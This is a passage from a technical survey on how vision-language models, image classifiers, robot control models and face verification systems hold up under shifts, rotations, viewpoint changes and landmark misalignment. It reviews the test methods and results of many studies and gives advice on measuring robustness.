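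An operator could use stability to decide which answers a person should check. Stability correlated strongly with the model's confidence (0.76, where 1 is a perfect match), so it partly measures the same thing, but it is available even when a service doesn't report confidence. One model's stability may also help predict whether another model is correct. Rosenfeld and colleagues used the stability of small open models to predict which of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers were correct. Their method identified 40% of the correct answers, and 92% of the answers it selected were right. At the same precision, Gemini's own confidence identified 21% of the correct answers.

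But stability doesn't prove that an answer is correct. About one in eight of the stable answers was wrong.

### Answers that hold while the model's internal state moves

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, first published in February 2026 and later revised, Wani, Suglia and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. They tested eight models from the Qwen3-VL, Gemma-3 and LLaVA-OneVision families with nearly the same visual changes. They counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, instead of having the model write one. This removes the effects of random decoding and differences in wording, but it requires access to the probabilities, and the result may differ from what a user would see. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 44% this way, compared with 66% for the smaller 8B version.

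For Qwen3-VL-2B on SeedBench, shifts changed 6.2% of the answers and affected 16.8% of the pictures. These figures almost match the 2025 result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, although the model, questions and scoring were different.

Of 27,944 shifted copies, 694 turned a correct answer into a wrong one and 618 did the reverse. Because these changes mostly cancelled out, accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points, and a tester who compared only accuracy before and after would have concluded that shifts hardly mattered.

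A related mistake is to count only changes between right and wrong. This can overstate how stable a model's answers are, because a switch from one wrong answer to another counts as no change. *Consistency as Inductive Bias* (June 2026) uses this measure on 754 rotated geometry problems and reports 82.1% consistency for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 86.4% for Qwen3-VL-4B. Rotation made 78 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's correct answers wrong and 57 of its wrong answers correct.

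To measure hidden changes, Wani and colleagues extracted embeddings from the last layer of the model's language component. They compared the distance between the embeddings of an original picture and its altered copy with the average distance between unrelated pictures. A similarity score such as 0.99 is hard to interpret without this baseline. In Qwen3-VL-2B, shifts moved the embedding by 4% of the average distance between unrelated pictures, rotations by 9% and text overlays by 78%.

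The evidence for hidden instability is therefore much stronger for text overlays than for small movements. Even the 78% figure needs some caution, because these embeddings came from the model's free-form answers, and a change of wording would also move them. In Gemma-3-4B, overlays moved the embedding by only 18%, slightly less than rotations did.

For a geometric test, the margin between the log-probabilities of the chosen option and the runner-up may be more useful. If it shrinks as the picture turns, the answer is getting closer to changing even though the text is still the same.

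Larger models were not reliably more stable. Shifts affected 23% of the pictures with Gemma-3 4B and 36% with Gemma-3 12B, although the 12B model was more accurate (53% versus 47%). LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B was the most stable of the eight models across all changes but also the least accurate, at 33%.

### Recognising a rotated object and judging a rotation

A model can name an object in a rotated picture without being able to tell that the picture is a rotated copy of another. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, first published in April and later revised, compared these tasks. They showed each model two pictures and gave it one of three prompts:

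- name the main object, from a list of seven
- say whether the object is, for example, a dog
- say whether rotating the first picture could produce the second

In the rotation task, half the pairs showed a picture and a rotated copy of it. The other half showed a picture and a rotated copy of a different one, so guessing would score 50%. The photographs and sketches were rotated by 90°, 180° or 270°. A separate test used 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 scripts, some of them rare, rotated by 10° to 90°.

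| Model (2026 results) | Naming the object: photographs, sketches | Judging the rotation: photographs, sketches | Judging the rotation: scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100%, 94.5% | 59.4%, 52.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 100%, 96.5% | 77.7%, 57.3% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 100%, 96.5% | 50.3%, 50.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 100%, 96.0% | 64.6%, 52.8% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100%, 94.5% | 99.5%, 92.3% | 75.6% |
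| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 100%, 97.5% | 92.7%, 86.5% | 76.9% |

The naming scores don't prove that the models recognised the rotated objects. The models had to name the main object in "these images", and one of the two images was upright, so a model could answer from that one. A robustness test should show only the rotated image.

Models score low on judging rotation partly because they tend to answer "No". Qwen3-VL-8B rejected almost every pair of characters, including 98% of the true rotations. On Malayalam characters, adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the share of true rotations that GPT-5.2 accepted from 34% to 85%, while its correct rejections fell only from 94% to 91%. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the same examples raised acceptance from 6% to 51%, but correct rejections fell from 98% to 66%. Reporting only one of these rates could make the prompt look much better or worse than it is.

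Changes of scale were easier, at least with familiar letters. All six models were at least 98% accurate at judging whether two printed English letters matched when one was between 10% and 90% of the other's size. On the 50 scripts, accuracy was between 74% and 83%. Size was not the only difficulty there, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected 37% of the pairs from these scripts even when the two pictures were identical.

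Qiu and colleagues also found that the image encoder in Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave fairly similar embeddings to a character and its rotated copy. They suggest that the encoder retains the information and the language component loses it. This is possible, but two different characters might also have similar embeddings, because both are thin black strokes on white. The comparison with unrelated pictures would help here too.

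A third task is predicting the result of a rotation. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* used 342 short strings that become other readable strings when rotated 180 degrees. In results from June 2026, Qwen2.5-VL-3B read 99% of them correctly both before and after the rotation. When it saw only the original and had to predict the rotated string, it was right 0.3% of the time, and the best of nine models reached 6%.

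*Sophon* (November 2026) reports a similar weakness in a newer model on another judgement task. The model, which the paper calls "Opus" without giving a version number, correctly identified 54% of the time which way a pattern of dots had turned, where guessing would score 50%. It identified a change of scale 96% of the time. Such results matter for software that has to compare parts or follow instructions about turning them, but they don't show how often a slight tilt would change the answer to an ordinary question.

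### Newer models and random decoding

No published test of small movements appears to cover the vision-language models released in the second half of 2026. The closest recent evidence is *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (September 2026), in which Jung, Jeong and colleagues made 15 slightly brighter or darker copies of each picture in a collection of science questions. At least one copy changed GPT-5.5's final answer for 9.6% of the pictures, and that of Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, for 21.7%. Brightness is not a geometric change, so these figures show only that newer closed models can still be sensitive to slight changes in a picture.

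Jung and colleagues tested small rotations on two open models. They turned medical images by 1.5° to 4° and tried up to 15 angles before concluding that an answer was stable. The answer changed for 57% of 192 images with Qwen3-VL-8B and 63% of 200 with Gemma-3-12B. If each angle independently had a 5.5% chance of changing the answer, trying 15 angles would also change it for 57% of images, so these results are not necessarily worse than the earlier ones for shifts. The models also wrote out their reasoning, and one different word early on can lead to a different conclusion.

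Repeated tries can also make random decoding look like a failure of robustness. Many services choose each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different answers. If this independently changes the answer in 2% of requests, 15 requests per picture will produce at least one change for 26% of the pictures, even if nobody alters them. A rate of 1.6% would be enough to produce the 21.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Jung and colleagues used deterministic decoding "where available", so we don't know how much randomness affected the closed models. They found that 31 of the 41 pictures that changed GPT-5.5's answer also changed Qwen3-VL-8B's. The models may share a weakness, but random decoding could also contribute to this overlap, because it would change answers to hard questions more often.

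A tester can measure how often answers change without any alteration by sending each unaltered picture as many times as they send altered versions of it. If 5% of the pictures get at least one different answer when unaltered and 20% do when shifted, the difference of 15 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect of shifting than the full 20%.

Turning off random sampling is still worthwhile, but it may not make every run identical. For the open models, Jung and colleagues also processed one request at a time and used software settings that made the calculations repeatable. When they reran one complete test, all 1,040 answers were the same. Users of a closed service usually can't control these settings.

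### Resizing inside the service

Resizing can change the size of a shift before the picture reaches the model. LLaVA-1.5-7B resizes pictures to 336 by 336 pixels, so if the original is 1,024 pixels wide, a 4-pixel shift becomes about 1.3 pixels and a 16-pixel shift becomes about 5. Another model might keep the picture at full size. Wani and colleagues therefore rank the kinds of change within each model family, and don't assume that a shift of the same number of pixels is equally challenging for every family.

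Padding and cropping are affected even more. Adding 16 pixels to every side of a 1,024-pixel picture makes it 1,056 pixels wide. Shrinking it back to 1,024 pixels makes everything in it 3% smaller, so a test of borders also tests a change in scale.

The best precaution is to resize the pictures to a size that the service accepts unchanged, and then move their content. Jung and colleagues did this with limits of 1,280 pixels for Qwen3-VL and 896 for Gemma-3. If a service doesn't publish its limit, the tester can express shifts as a percentage of the picture's width and repeat part of the test at two or three sizes.

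Tests should also include shifts that are not whole multiples of the patch size. Many current encoders divide a picture into a grid of non-overlapping square patches. Shifman and Weiss found that DINOv2's confidence rose and fell regularly as the picture moved across this grid. A test that used only shifts of one full patch could miss the worst positions.

### Scoring questions whose answer depends on rotation

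A correct model can look unstable if the test includes questions whose answers should change. Suppose rotating the images by 180 degrees changes the correct answer to 20 of 100 questions, such as "Is the car facing left?" A model that answers every question correctly before and after the rotation will give the same answer to only 80 of them, so its consistency will be 80%. A model that ignores rotation will score 100%, even though it gets each of the other 20 questions wrong at least once.

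Rosenfeld and colleagues separated orientation-dependent questions from the others in an additional test with rotations from 0° to 330° in steps of 30°. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed much more often, as they should, but a considerable number of the other answers changed too. The main rotation results include both kinds of question. A 30° turn reverses few answers about left and right, but it may change some about objects near the middle of the picture, so the figures of 14% to 30% probably include a few correct changes.

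Wani and colleagues had the same concern about spatial questions and ran a check on 100 other pictures. Blurring and JPEG compression, which can't move an object to the other side, changed 8.0% and 7.4% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers. The model therefore changes some answers even when the correct one stays the same, but the check doesn't show how many of the changes after rotation were mistakes.

A tester who has already listed which answers are fixed, which move and which are withheld can score each kind differently:

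1. For fixed answers, report consistency and accuracy.
2. For answers that move, report only accuracy, using the correct answer for each angle.
3. For withheld answers, leave those angles out or accept a reply that the picture is ambiguous.
4. Reword any question that could refer to either the picture or the original scene. The one about the climbing squirrel could become "Is the squirrel's head nearer the top of the picture as shown?"

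The well-known drawing that looks like a duck one way up and a rabbit when turned belongs in the third group. *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (September 2026) tested five LLaVA-family models on it. All favoured "duck" near 0°, but they switched to "rabbit" at different angles. There is no correct angle for the switch, so a tester would need people's answers to the same pictures before calling any model wrong.

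Tests that ask whether one picture is a rotation of another need the same care. In Braille, the letters d, f, h and j have the same three-dot shape, each a quarter turn from the one before. If a test pairs a d with a rotated f and expects the answer "No, this is not a rotation", it will mark a correct answer as wrong.

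## Testing recognition from changed viewpoints

When a camera moves around a chair, some surfaces come into view and others become hidden. So rearranging the pixels of one photograph can't produce the new view, just as it can't when a head turns.

Near and far parts of an object also move by different amounts. If a camera moves sideways by a distance b, a point at a distance Z in front of it moves across the picture by

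shift = F · b / Z

where F is the camera's focal length in pixels. With F = 1,000, moving the camera 10 cm shifts a chair leg 1 metre away by 100 pixels and one 1.5 metres away by 67. The gap between the legs changes by 33 pixels, and a different part of the wall shows behind them. No single shift, rotation or stretch of the original picture can reproduce this. Turning a camera without moving its lens is a simpler case, because each pixel's new position doesn't depend on distance. Software can therefore imitate it with a single photograph.

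Describing a viewpoint takes six numbers, three for the camera's position and three for its direction.

### Sources of test images

The most realistic test images are photographs of the same object from many sides. The CO3D collection has 1.5 million such images of about 19,000 objects, taken from videos that crowd workers filmed while walking around each object. But a tester can use only the filmed viewpoints, and other things change along with the viewpoint. The background is different from each side, the camera may lose focus, and something may briefly block the view.

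A 3D model lets the tester choose any viewpoint and keep everything else fixed, but the model may not look real. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2018), Alcorn, Li and colleagues bought about 100 models and kept the 30 best. They checked these from ordinary angles, and the classifier Inception-v3 recognised them 83% of the time, compared with 77% for ImageNet photographs. This check matters because a classifier that fails on an ordinary view of a 3D model may be reacting to artificial textures or lighting. Many such tests also use a plain background, which removes a clue that photographs provide.

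Software can also reconstruct a real object from photographs. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, is a network trained on pictures of an object from known camera positions. For any point in space and viewing direction, it gives a colour c and a density τ. To compute a pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera and adds up the colours at points along it:

pixel colour = Σ Tᵢ (1 − exp(−τᵢ δᵢ)) cᵢ

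Here δᵢ is the distance to the next point, and Tᵢ is the share of light that gets past everything in front of point i. The rendered image can look like a photograph, but small errors in the reconstruction can change a classifier's prediction. A tester should therefore confirm some failures with a real camera.

### The search for failing poses

Alcorn and colleagues placed their 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture, at random angles, positions and distances. Inception-v3 labeled the median object correctly in only 3% of its poses. Some of the poses showed buses upside down or objects far from the camera, so the figure doesn't measure accuracy on the views a car's camera would normally capture.

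They also measured sensitivity to smaller changes. Starting from random poses that the classifier had labelled correctly, they changed one pose parameter at a time and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. This change was typically 8° of pitch, 9° of roll, 10° of yaw, 2 pixels sideways or 4.5 pixels up or down. However, because the starting poses were random, many may already have been close to ones that the classifier would get wrong. The search could also have missed smaller changes that cause errors, because it tried only 100 values for each parameter.

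Gradients worked better for viewpoint changes than they had for flat rotations and shifts. Alcorn and colleagues estimated them by rendering the object in two slightly different poses and comparing the losses. Their search started from the best of 300 random poses and got the model to output a chosen wrong label in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search.

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, looked for a whole region of failing viewpoints instead of a single one, because nobody can place a handheld camera exactly. They chose a probability distribution p over viewpoints to maximise

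average loss over viewpoints drawn from p + λ H(p)

H is the entropy, which is higher when the distribution is more spread out, and λ sets its weight. The search draws 50 viewpoints, renders them, moves the distribution towards those with the highest loss, and repeats this 100 times.

The test used 100 objects, each reconstructed from 100 pictures of a 3D model. The camera could turn all the way around the object on one axis, up to 70° either way on a second and up to 30° either way on the third, and its position could change slightly. ResNet-50 misclassified 54% of random viewpoints in this range. It misclassified 98% of the reconstructions and 91% of the original 3D models when they were viewed from the centre of the distribution that the search found. ViT-B/16, a more modern design, misclassified slightly fewer, at 92% and 88%.

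The gap in failure rates between reconstructions and originals was much larger when the camera moved without turning. In this case, ResNet-50 failed on 67% of the reconstructions but only 46% of the originals, so reconstruction errors probably caused many of the apparent failures.

The search still found a failing viewpoint for 79% of the reconstructed objects when it was limited to a quarter of each rotation range and no change of position. It found one for 85% when limited to rotations, shifts and scalings that a flat picture can also undergo, compared with 98% when the camera could move freely, so hidden surfaces explain only some of the failures.

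Dong and colleagues then photographed eight real objects with a phone, reconstructed them and filmed each one from viewpoints near the predicted one. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the frames for seven objects, but none of the frames for the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side. They also made a test set, ImageNet-V, from 10,000 of the failing views. None of 40 classifiers scored above 50% on it, although most scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views. Because the search had selected the pictures to fool ResNet-50, these scores measure how widely other classifiers share its failures and don't estimate how often a classifier would fail in use.

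### Training on failing viewpoints

Alcorn and colleagues trained the AlexNet network on misclassified poses of their 30 objects. Its error rate on new poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but little of this improvement carried over to other objects of the same kind. The network still misclassified 89.2% of the poses of seven objects it had not seen.

Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, used many more objects, with ten synthetic models for each of 100 ImageNet classes. They trained on nine of the ten and tested on the last. Training alternated between two steps:

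1. Search for several separate regions of failing viewpoints around each object.
2. Train the classifier on views from those regions, mixed with ordinary ImageNet photographs. Objects of the same class sometimes share their failing viewpoints, which gives the classifier more variety.

| ResNet-50's accuracy on | Before | After training on failing viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 85.6% | 85.7% |
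| Rendered failing viewpoints | 9.0% | 59.6% |
| CO3D photographs | 64.7% | 66.0% |
| ObjectNet, photographs with unusual poses and backgrounds | 35.9% | 37.4% |

Adding random views instead of failing ones raised accuracy on the rendered failing viewpoints to only 33.5%, so searching for failing views helped on renderings. But training on the failing views improved accuracy by 51 percentage points on those renderings and by less than 2 points on real photographs. The classifier may have partly learned what the renderings look like. The photographs also contain fewer extreme views, and they present other difficulties, such as clutter, that this training didn't address. A developer who trains on renderings should therefore measure the improvement on photographs. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) extends the method with a certified range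 of viewpoints.

### Accidental viewpoints

Some viewpoints hide an object's shape from any viewer. A painting seen exactly edge-on looks like a thin strip, and a viewer can't tell from the image whether it is a painting, a mirror or a shelf. Researchers call this an accidental viewpoint because it depends on an exact alignment of camera and object. If the painting is 60 cm wide, moving the camera 5° around it reveals the front as a strip that looks about 5 cm wide.

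Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Not all Views are Created Equal*, looked for such viewpoints in the embeddings of nine image encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2. They gave each viewpoint an instability score:

instability(v) = average of d(g(I(v)), g(I(u))) over nearby viewpoints u

Here I(v) is the picture taken from viewpoint v, g is the encoder and d is a distance between embeddings. They called the views with the highest 3% of scores unstable, then used clustering to divide them into two groups. One contained mostly accidental views, and the other contained views that are probably rare in the training data, such as a cushion from an uncommon angle.

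The encoders agreed much more about accidental views than about rare ones. On a scale where 1 means two encoders picked exactly the same views, the average overlap was 0.52 for accidental views and 0.12 for rare ones. This fits the idea that accidental views come from the geometry of the scene, while trouble with rare views depends on what each encoder learned. The overlap for stable views was 0.99, but it would be about 0.94 even if each encoder labelled a random 97% of views as stable.

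Accuracy fell in both groups. On computer-generated pictures of household goods, CLIP's five best guesses included the right category for 69% of stable views, 43% of rare ones and 3% of accidental ones. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings did much better on accidental views, with accuracy between 63% and 80% across the nine encoders. An accidental view can therefore still contain clues to the category, such as colour, or a strip-like outline, which is most likely to come from a flat object. But it doesn't show the object's shape, so even a better model could only guess the shape.

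A test should count accidental views as "withheld" and accept a request for another picture. People should decide which views are accidental, because automatic grouping does not always match human judgment. When a person labelled 2,000 views, the automatic grouping matched their labels 88% of the time for the encoder DINO but only 69% for CLIP.

### People and models on unusual poses

People can usually recognise an object in an unusual pose if they have time. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) measured how much time people need. They rendered 3D models of 51 everyday objects without a background, and used a network called EfficientNet to choose the poses. The final set had 51 upright pictures, 51 rotated ones that EfficientNet recognised and 45 that it did not.

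Twenty-four people chose between two names for each object, the correct one and a wrong one that EfficientNet had ranked highly. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, and flickering noise then followed to interrupt further processing. Later, they saw the same pictures again with no time limit and took about two seconds on average. The models chose between the same two names, so guessing would score 50%.

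| Viewer (2024 results) | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

Rotation did not affect people's accuracy when they had unlimited time, but when limited to 40 milliseconds they did about as well as the classifiers. Gemini was the only vision-language model to match people who had unlimited time, and its Pro version scored 96.6%. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have been trained on more rotated objects, or even on these 3D models, which were available online.

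The test was harder for the classifiers than random poses would have been, because EfficientNet had failed on almost half of the rotated pictures. An earlier study found that it fails on only 14.5% of random poses. The five classifiers averaged 80.0% on the poses that EfficientNet recognised and 54.2% on the others. Weighting these scores to match the 14.5% failure rate raises the overall average from 67% to about 76%. People would still be well ahead, because they recognised nearly all the objects in both groups.

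The five classifiers did much better with small changes of viewpoint, scoring between 91% and 100% when the objects were only 10° from their usual poses. This is far better than one would expect from the 2018 results, but the classifiers were newer, the starting poses were ordinary, and choosing between two names is easier than choosing among 1,000.

Although people at 40 milliseconds scored about the same as the classifiers, they made different mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues measured this with

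κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two viewers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pictures by chance, which gives a κ of zero. The classifiers' errors matched one another significantly more than they matched people's errors. For example, all five classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, apparently because of its thin legs, while most people recognised it from its overall structure.

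### Viewing time and the human-tolerated range

The rule that a model should tolerate whatever "humans read as the same input" needs to specify a viewing time. The rotated pictures in this experiment would count as the same input with no time limit, but not at 150 milliseconds. Hu and colleagues showed their car photographs for 200 milliseconds, followed by noise. If they had used the same procedure for unusual poses, they might have excluded many that people can recognise in two seconds.

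How long people should see each picture depends on the purpose of the test. If testers want to know whether a picture contains enough information for a correct answer, they should give people as long as they want. A failure then suggests an accidental viewpoint or an ambiguous object, whereas a failure after 40 milliseconds may only mean that the person needed longer. To set a standard for a system that replaces a person, testers can allow as much time as the person has in the job. Someone sorting parcels may get a glance, but an officer comparing passport photographs has several seconds. A short limit is a poor excuse for a model's failures, since a model can process a picture for longer if its design allows.

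### Robot control models

A change of viewpoint can have more serious consequences when a model controls a robot. A vision-language-action model takes camera pictures and an instruction, such as "pick up the soup", and outputs movements for a robot arm. If someone bumps the camera, the objects move in the picture, but the arm must still make the same movement. The model has to tell whether the camera or the objects moved.

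Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten such models in simulation, changing the position, direction and field of view of the camera that watches the scene. These are five of their results:

| Model (October 2025) | Tasks completed, original camera | Tasks completed, changed camera |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, with an extra camera on the wrist | 97.1% | 59.7% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, scene camera only | 95.3% | 16.8% |
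| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% |

The wrist camera helped OpenVLA-OFT considerably, but the test never moved that camera relative to the arm. The improvement shows that a second, undisturbed view is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model handled the changed view well.

Newer models still complete fewer tasks when the camera changes. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 completed 96.8% of the standard tasks but 65.7% of those with a changed camera. A high overall robustness score can hide this weakness. The model presented in *ΔWAM* (2026) completed 87.8% of all the altered tasks, more than any competitor, but only 60.9% of those with a changed camera, almost 15 percentage points below the best competitor.

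Training on matched views gave one of the largest improvements. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) rendered the same moment of a task from the usual camera and from a moved one. They trained the model π0.5 to predict the demonstrated movement from each image and added a penalty when the two predictions differed. They blacked out the wrist camera throughout so the model could not use it to compensate for the moved camera.

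| Training | Original camera | Changed camera |
|---|---|---|
| Original camera only | 91.1% | 16.8% |
| Matched views, no penalty | 93.6% | 79.8% |
| Matched views, with penalty | 94.2% | 87.2% |
| Penalty applied to mismatched moments | 50.8% | 25.8% |

Most of the gain came from training on more viewpoints, and the penalty added another 7 points. The last row shows that the penalty helps only when both pictures show the same moment. The training and test camera positions came from the same families, which made the test easier, but some of the benefit remained when the researchers left part of the range of positions out of training. On a real robot, the success rate with a new camera position rose from 53.3% to 74.4%, with ten attempts per task and camera position.

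The model trained only on the original camera completed 45.7% of tasks when the camera's direction changed, 13.2% when it moved around the scene and 1.1% when its distance or scale changed. Direction changes may have been easiest because turning a camera in place doesn't reveal surfaces that were hidden behind others. But the three kinds of change may not have been equally large, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

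Training on more viewpoints cannot fix every failure. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) presents a robot model that works with moving and even handheld cameras. The model fails mainly when the target is at the edge of the picture, the robot would have to reach too far, or part of the scene blocks the view. If the robot's own arm hides the object, the robot needs another camera or has to move its arm.

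## Testing face verification: alignment and thresholds

Most of the models discussed so far receive a picture as it is, but a face verification system aligns each face first, so most shifts, in-plane rotations and changes of scale never reach the encoder. A tester who transforms an already aligned face skips this correction and can make the system look much more fragile than it is. Assuming perfect alignment is also a mistake, because the software sometimes misjudges where the eyes or mouth are. Transforming the original photograph and then running the whole system on it avoids both errors.

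The result also depends on κ, the similarity threshold for accepting a pair, because a value that works for one way of preparing the images can be badly wrong for another.

### Five-point alignment

The usual method works in four steps:

1. A detector finds the face, and the software estimates the positions of five landmarks: the centres of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth.
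2. The software looks up where these points belong in a fixed template. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026) defines its template for a picture of 112 by 112 pixels, a common input size for face encoders.
3. It calculates the rotation, shift and uniform change of scale that bring the five points closest to the template.
4. It applies this transformation to the photograph and crops the result.

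The third step minimises

Σ ‖s R pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

Here pᵢ is a landmark's position in the photograph, qᵢ is its position in the template, s is the change of scale, R is the rotation and t is the shift.

If a phone tilts by 5°, the face and its landmarks rotate together in the image. The best-fitting rotation changes by 5° in the opposite direction, so the crop is almost the same. Small differences remain because the software interpolates from different pixels. The transformation can't correct a turned head, and it can't correct a stretched face because it scales height and width by the same factor.

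Alignment also helps with ordinary photographs. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) cites an early result in which alignment raised the accuracy of the encoder FaceNet from 98.87% to 99.63%, removing about two thirds of its errors.

### Testing without alignment

*KeyPoint Relative Position Encoding for Face Recognition* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2024) measured how skipping alignment affects face verification. The researchers trained a vision transformer, a network that divides a picture into patches, on aligned faces and tested it on IJB-C, a collection of photographs and video frames of 3,531 people. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, the model accepted 92% of same-person pairs when the faces were aligned, but 22% when the researchers only cropped each face to the detector's box and resized it.

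The second figure means that a product with no alignment step would reject almost four out of five legitimate users. A report that gave this rate for a product that aligned its faces properly would be wrong.

### Errors in the landmarks

Landmark software is not exact, even on clear portraits. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found that two widely used detectors placed the same landmarks 3.24 pixels apart in photographs 256 pixels wide, or about 1.8 pixels apart in the aligned crop. Using five points reduces the effect of an error in one of them. If the software misplaces one mouth corner by 5 pixels, the centre of the five points moves by only 1 pixel, although the crop may also turn or change size slightly. But if all five points are off by the same distance in the same direction, the crop shifts by that distance.

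In *ARoFace*, Saadabadi, Malakshan and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such errors by adding small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale to faces that the landmark software had already aligned. They used two encoders, trained with ArcFace and AdaFace, which are leading training methods. Both encoders held up well on high-quality faces but not on low-quality ones, where landmarks are also hardest to find.

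The table shows the share of same-person pairs accepted at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. IJB-B is an earlier, smaller version of IJB-C, and both mix high- and low-quality pictures.

| Encoder | IJB-B, aligned | IJB-B, misaligned | IJB-C, aligned | IJB-C, misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 92.09% | 45.74% | 95.31% | 16.17% |
| ArcFace, trained on misaligned faces | 92.85% | 61.09% | 95.69% | 28.92% |
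| AdaFace | 90.86% | 15.71% | 95.33% | 2.16% |
| AdaFace, trained on misaligned faces | 90.05% | 48.61% | 95.31% | 20.19% |

Misalignment does much more harm when the threshold is strict, allowing few false matches. At a looser false match rate of 1 in 100, it lowered ArcFace's acceptance of same-person pairs in IJB-B by only 5.5 percentage points, from 97.84% to 92.34%.

These figures don't predict how often a border kiosk would reject travellers. Saadabadi and colleagues call the alignment errors slight but give no limits for them in pixels or degrees, so it is unclear how often real software makes errors of this size. Benchmarks like these usually set the threshold from the same scores they are evaluating. If misalignment gives some pairs of strangers unusually high scores, the threshold rises and the system rejects more same-person pairs. An installed system would keep its old threshold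 and wrongly accept some of those pairs of strangers as matches.

### Training on the worst misalignments

To make an encoder more tolerant, Saadabadi and colleagues searched for a harmful misalignment of each training face, then trained on both the original and the misaligned copy:

minimise L(x) + max L(T(x))

L is the training loss, x is the aligned face and T is a combination of rotation, shift and scaling. The search takes one gradient step of random size, and two or three steps worked hardly any better. It limits the total distance the five landmarks may move so that the face stays recognisable. The template gives the landmarks' starting positions, so training needs no landmark detector.

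This training raised ArcFace's acceptance of misaligned same-person pairs by 15.35 percentage points on IJB-B and 12.75 on IJB-C, and AdaFace's by 32.90 and 18.03 points. But the ArcFace encoder still rejected 71% of the misaligned same-person pairs in IJB-C, so better training doesn't make up for bad landmarks.

Choosing harmful misalignments mattered because random ones improved results on TinyFace, a collection of faces that average 20 by 16 pixels, but made them much worse on IJB-B and IJB-C. Loose limits on the misalignments had a similar effect. When Saadabadi and colleagues raised the limit on scaling from 0.01 to 0.5, accuracy on TinyFace rose by less than 1 point, so a developer who tested only on tiny faces would have chosen the looser limit. But the share of same-person pairs accepted in IJB-B fell from 58% to 17%.

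In *DArFace*, Gulshad and Aldahlawi (2025) trained a model with local distortions, which slightly bend parts of the face, and a penalty when two altered copies of a face produced different embeddings. When they searched a collection for the person in each TinyFace picture, the right person came first for 69.39% of the pictures with DArFace, 68.45% with ARoFace and 64.78% with ArcFace. DArFace's training also included extra crops, low-resolution copies and colour changes. Without these it scored 68.70%, so the local distortions may account for little of its lead over ARoFace.

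Gulshad and Aldahlawi didn't test deliberately misaligned faces, so their results are only indirect evidence about alignment errors. The results also cast some doubt on whether ARoFace helps with ordinary pictures. With one training collection, their ARoFace encoder accepted 85.28% of same-person pairs in IJB-B at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, while plain ArcFace accepted 88.42%. Saadabadi and colleagues had reported that ARoFace raised the rate from 88.50% to 90.83% with the same collection. With a second collection, both teams found that ARoFace did better than ArcFace.

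### Giving the encoder the landmarks

Kim and colleagues changed the encoder's design instead of its training pictures. A vision transformer calculates how strongly each patch of a picture should influence every other patch. For patches i and j, the score is

e(i, j) = (Qᵢ · Kⱼ + B(i, j)) / √d

Q and K are lists of numbers computed from the patches' contents, d is the length of those lists, and B is an adjustment for position. In ordinary relative position encoding, B depends only on where the two patches lie relative to each other. Kim and colleagues made B also depend on where patch i lies relative to the five landmarks. If the face moves within the crop, the landmarks and the adjustments move with it.

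With this change, the encoder accepted 91.85% of same-person pairs in unaligned IJB-C pictures, compared with 21.62% for the plain transformer. On aligned pictures, the figures were 94.20% and 92.22%. A simpler version, in which B depended on the landmarks' positions in the picture but not on their distance from each patch, accepted only 14.91% of the unaligned pairs.

The method still needs landmarks, so it doesn't help when the software can't find them. Kim and colleagues argue that it tolerates landmark errors better than alignment does, because one bad landmark can move every pixel of an aligned crop, whereas with their method the encoder can still use the other four. The unaligned IJB-C pictures were mostly good enough for the software to find landmarks, which may be why the improvement was so large. On the low-quality faces in TinyFace, where real alignment failures are more likely,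 the share of searches that put the right person first rose only from 68.24% to 69.88%.

### Training against pixel attacks

Training a model to resist changes in pixel values can make it less tolerant of harmless movements. *PROVES* (Xie, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2021) reports this for a system that checks whether someone has replaced a face in a published photograph. The system stores the embeddings of the original faces and compares them with the embeddings of the faces in the edited copy.

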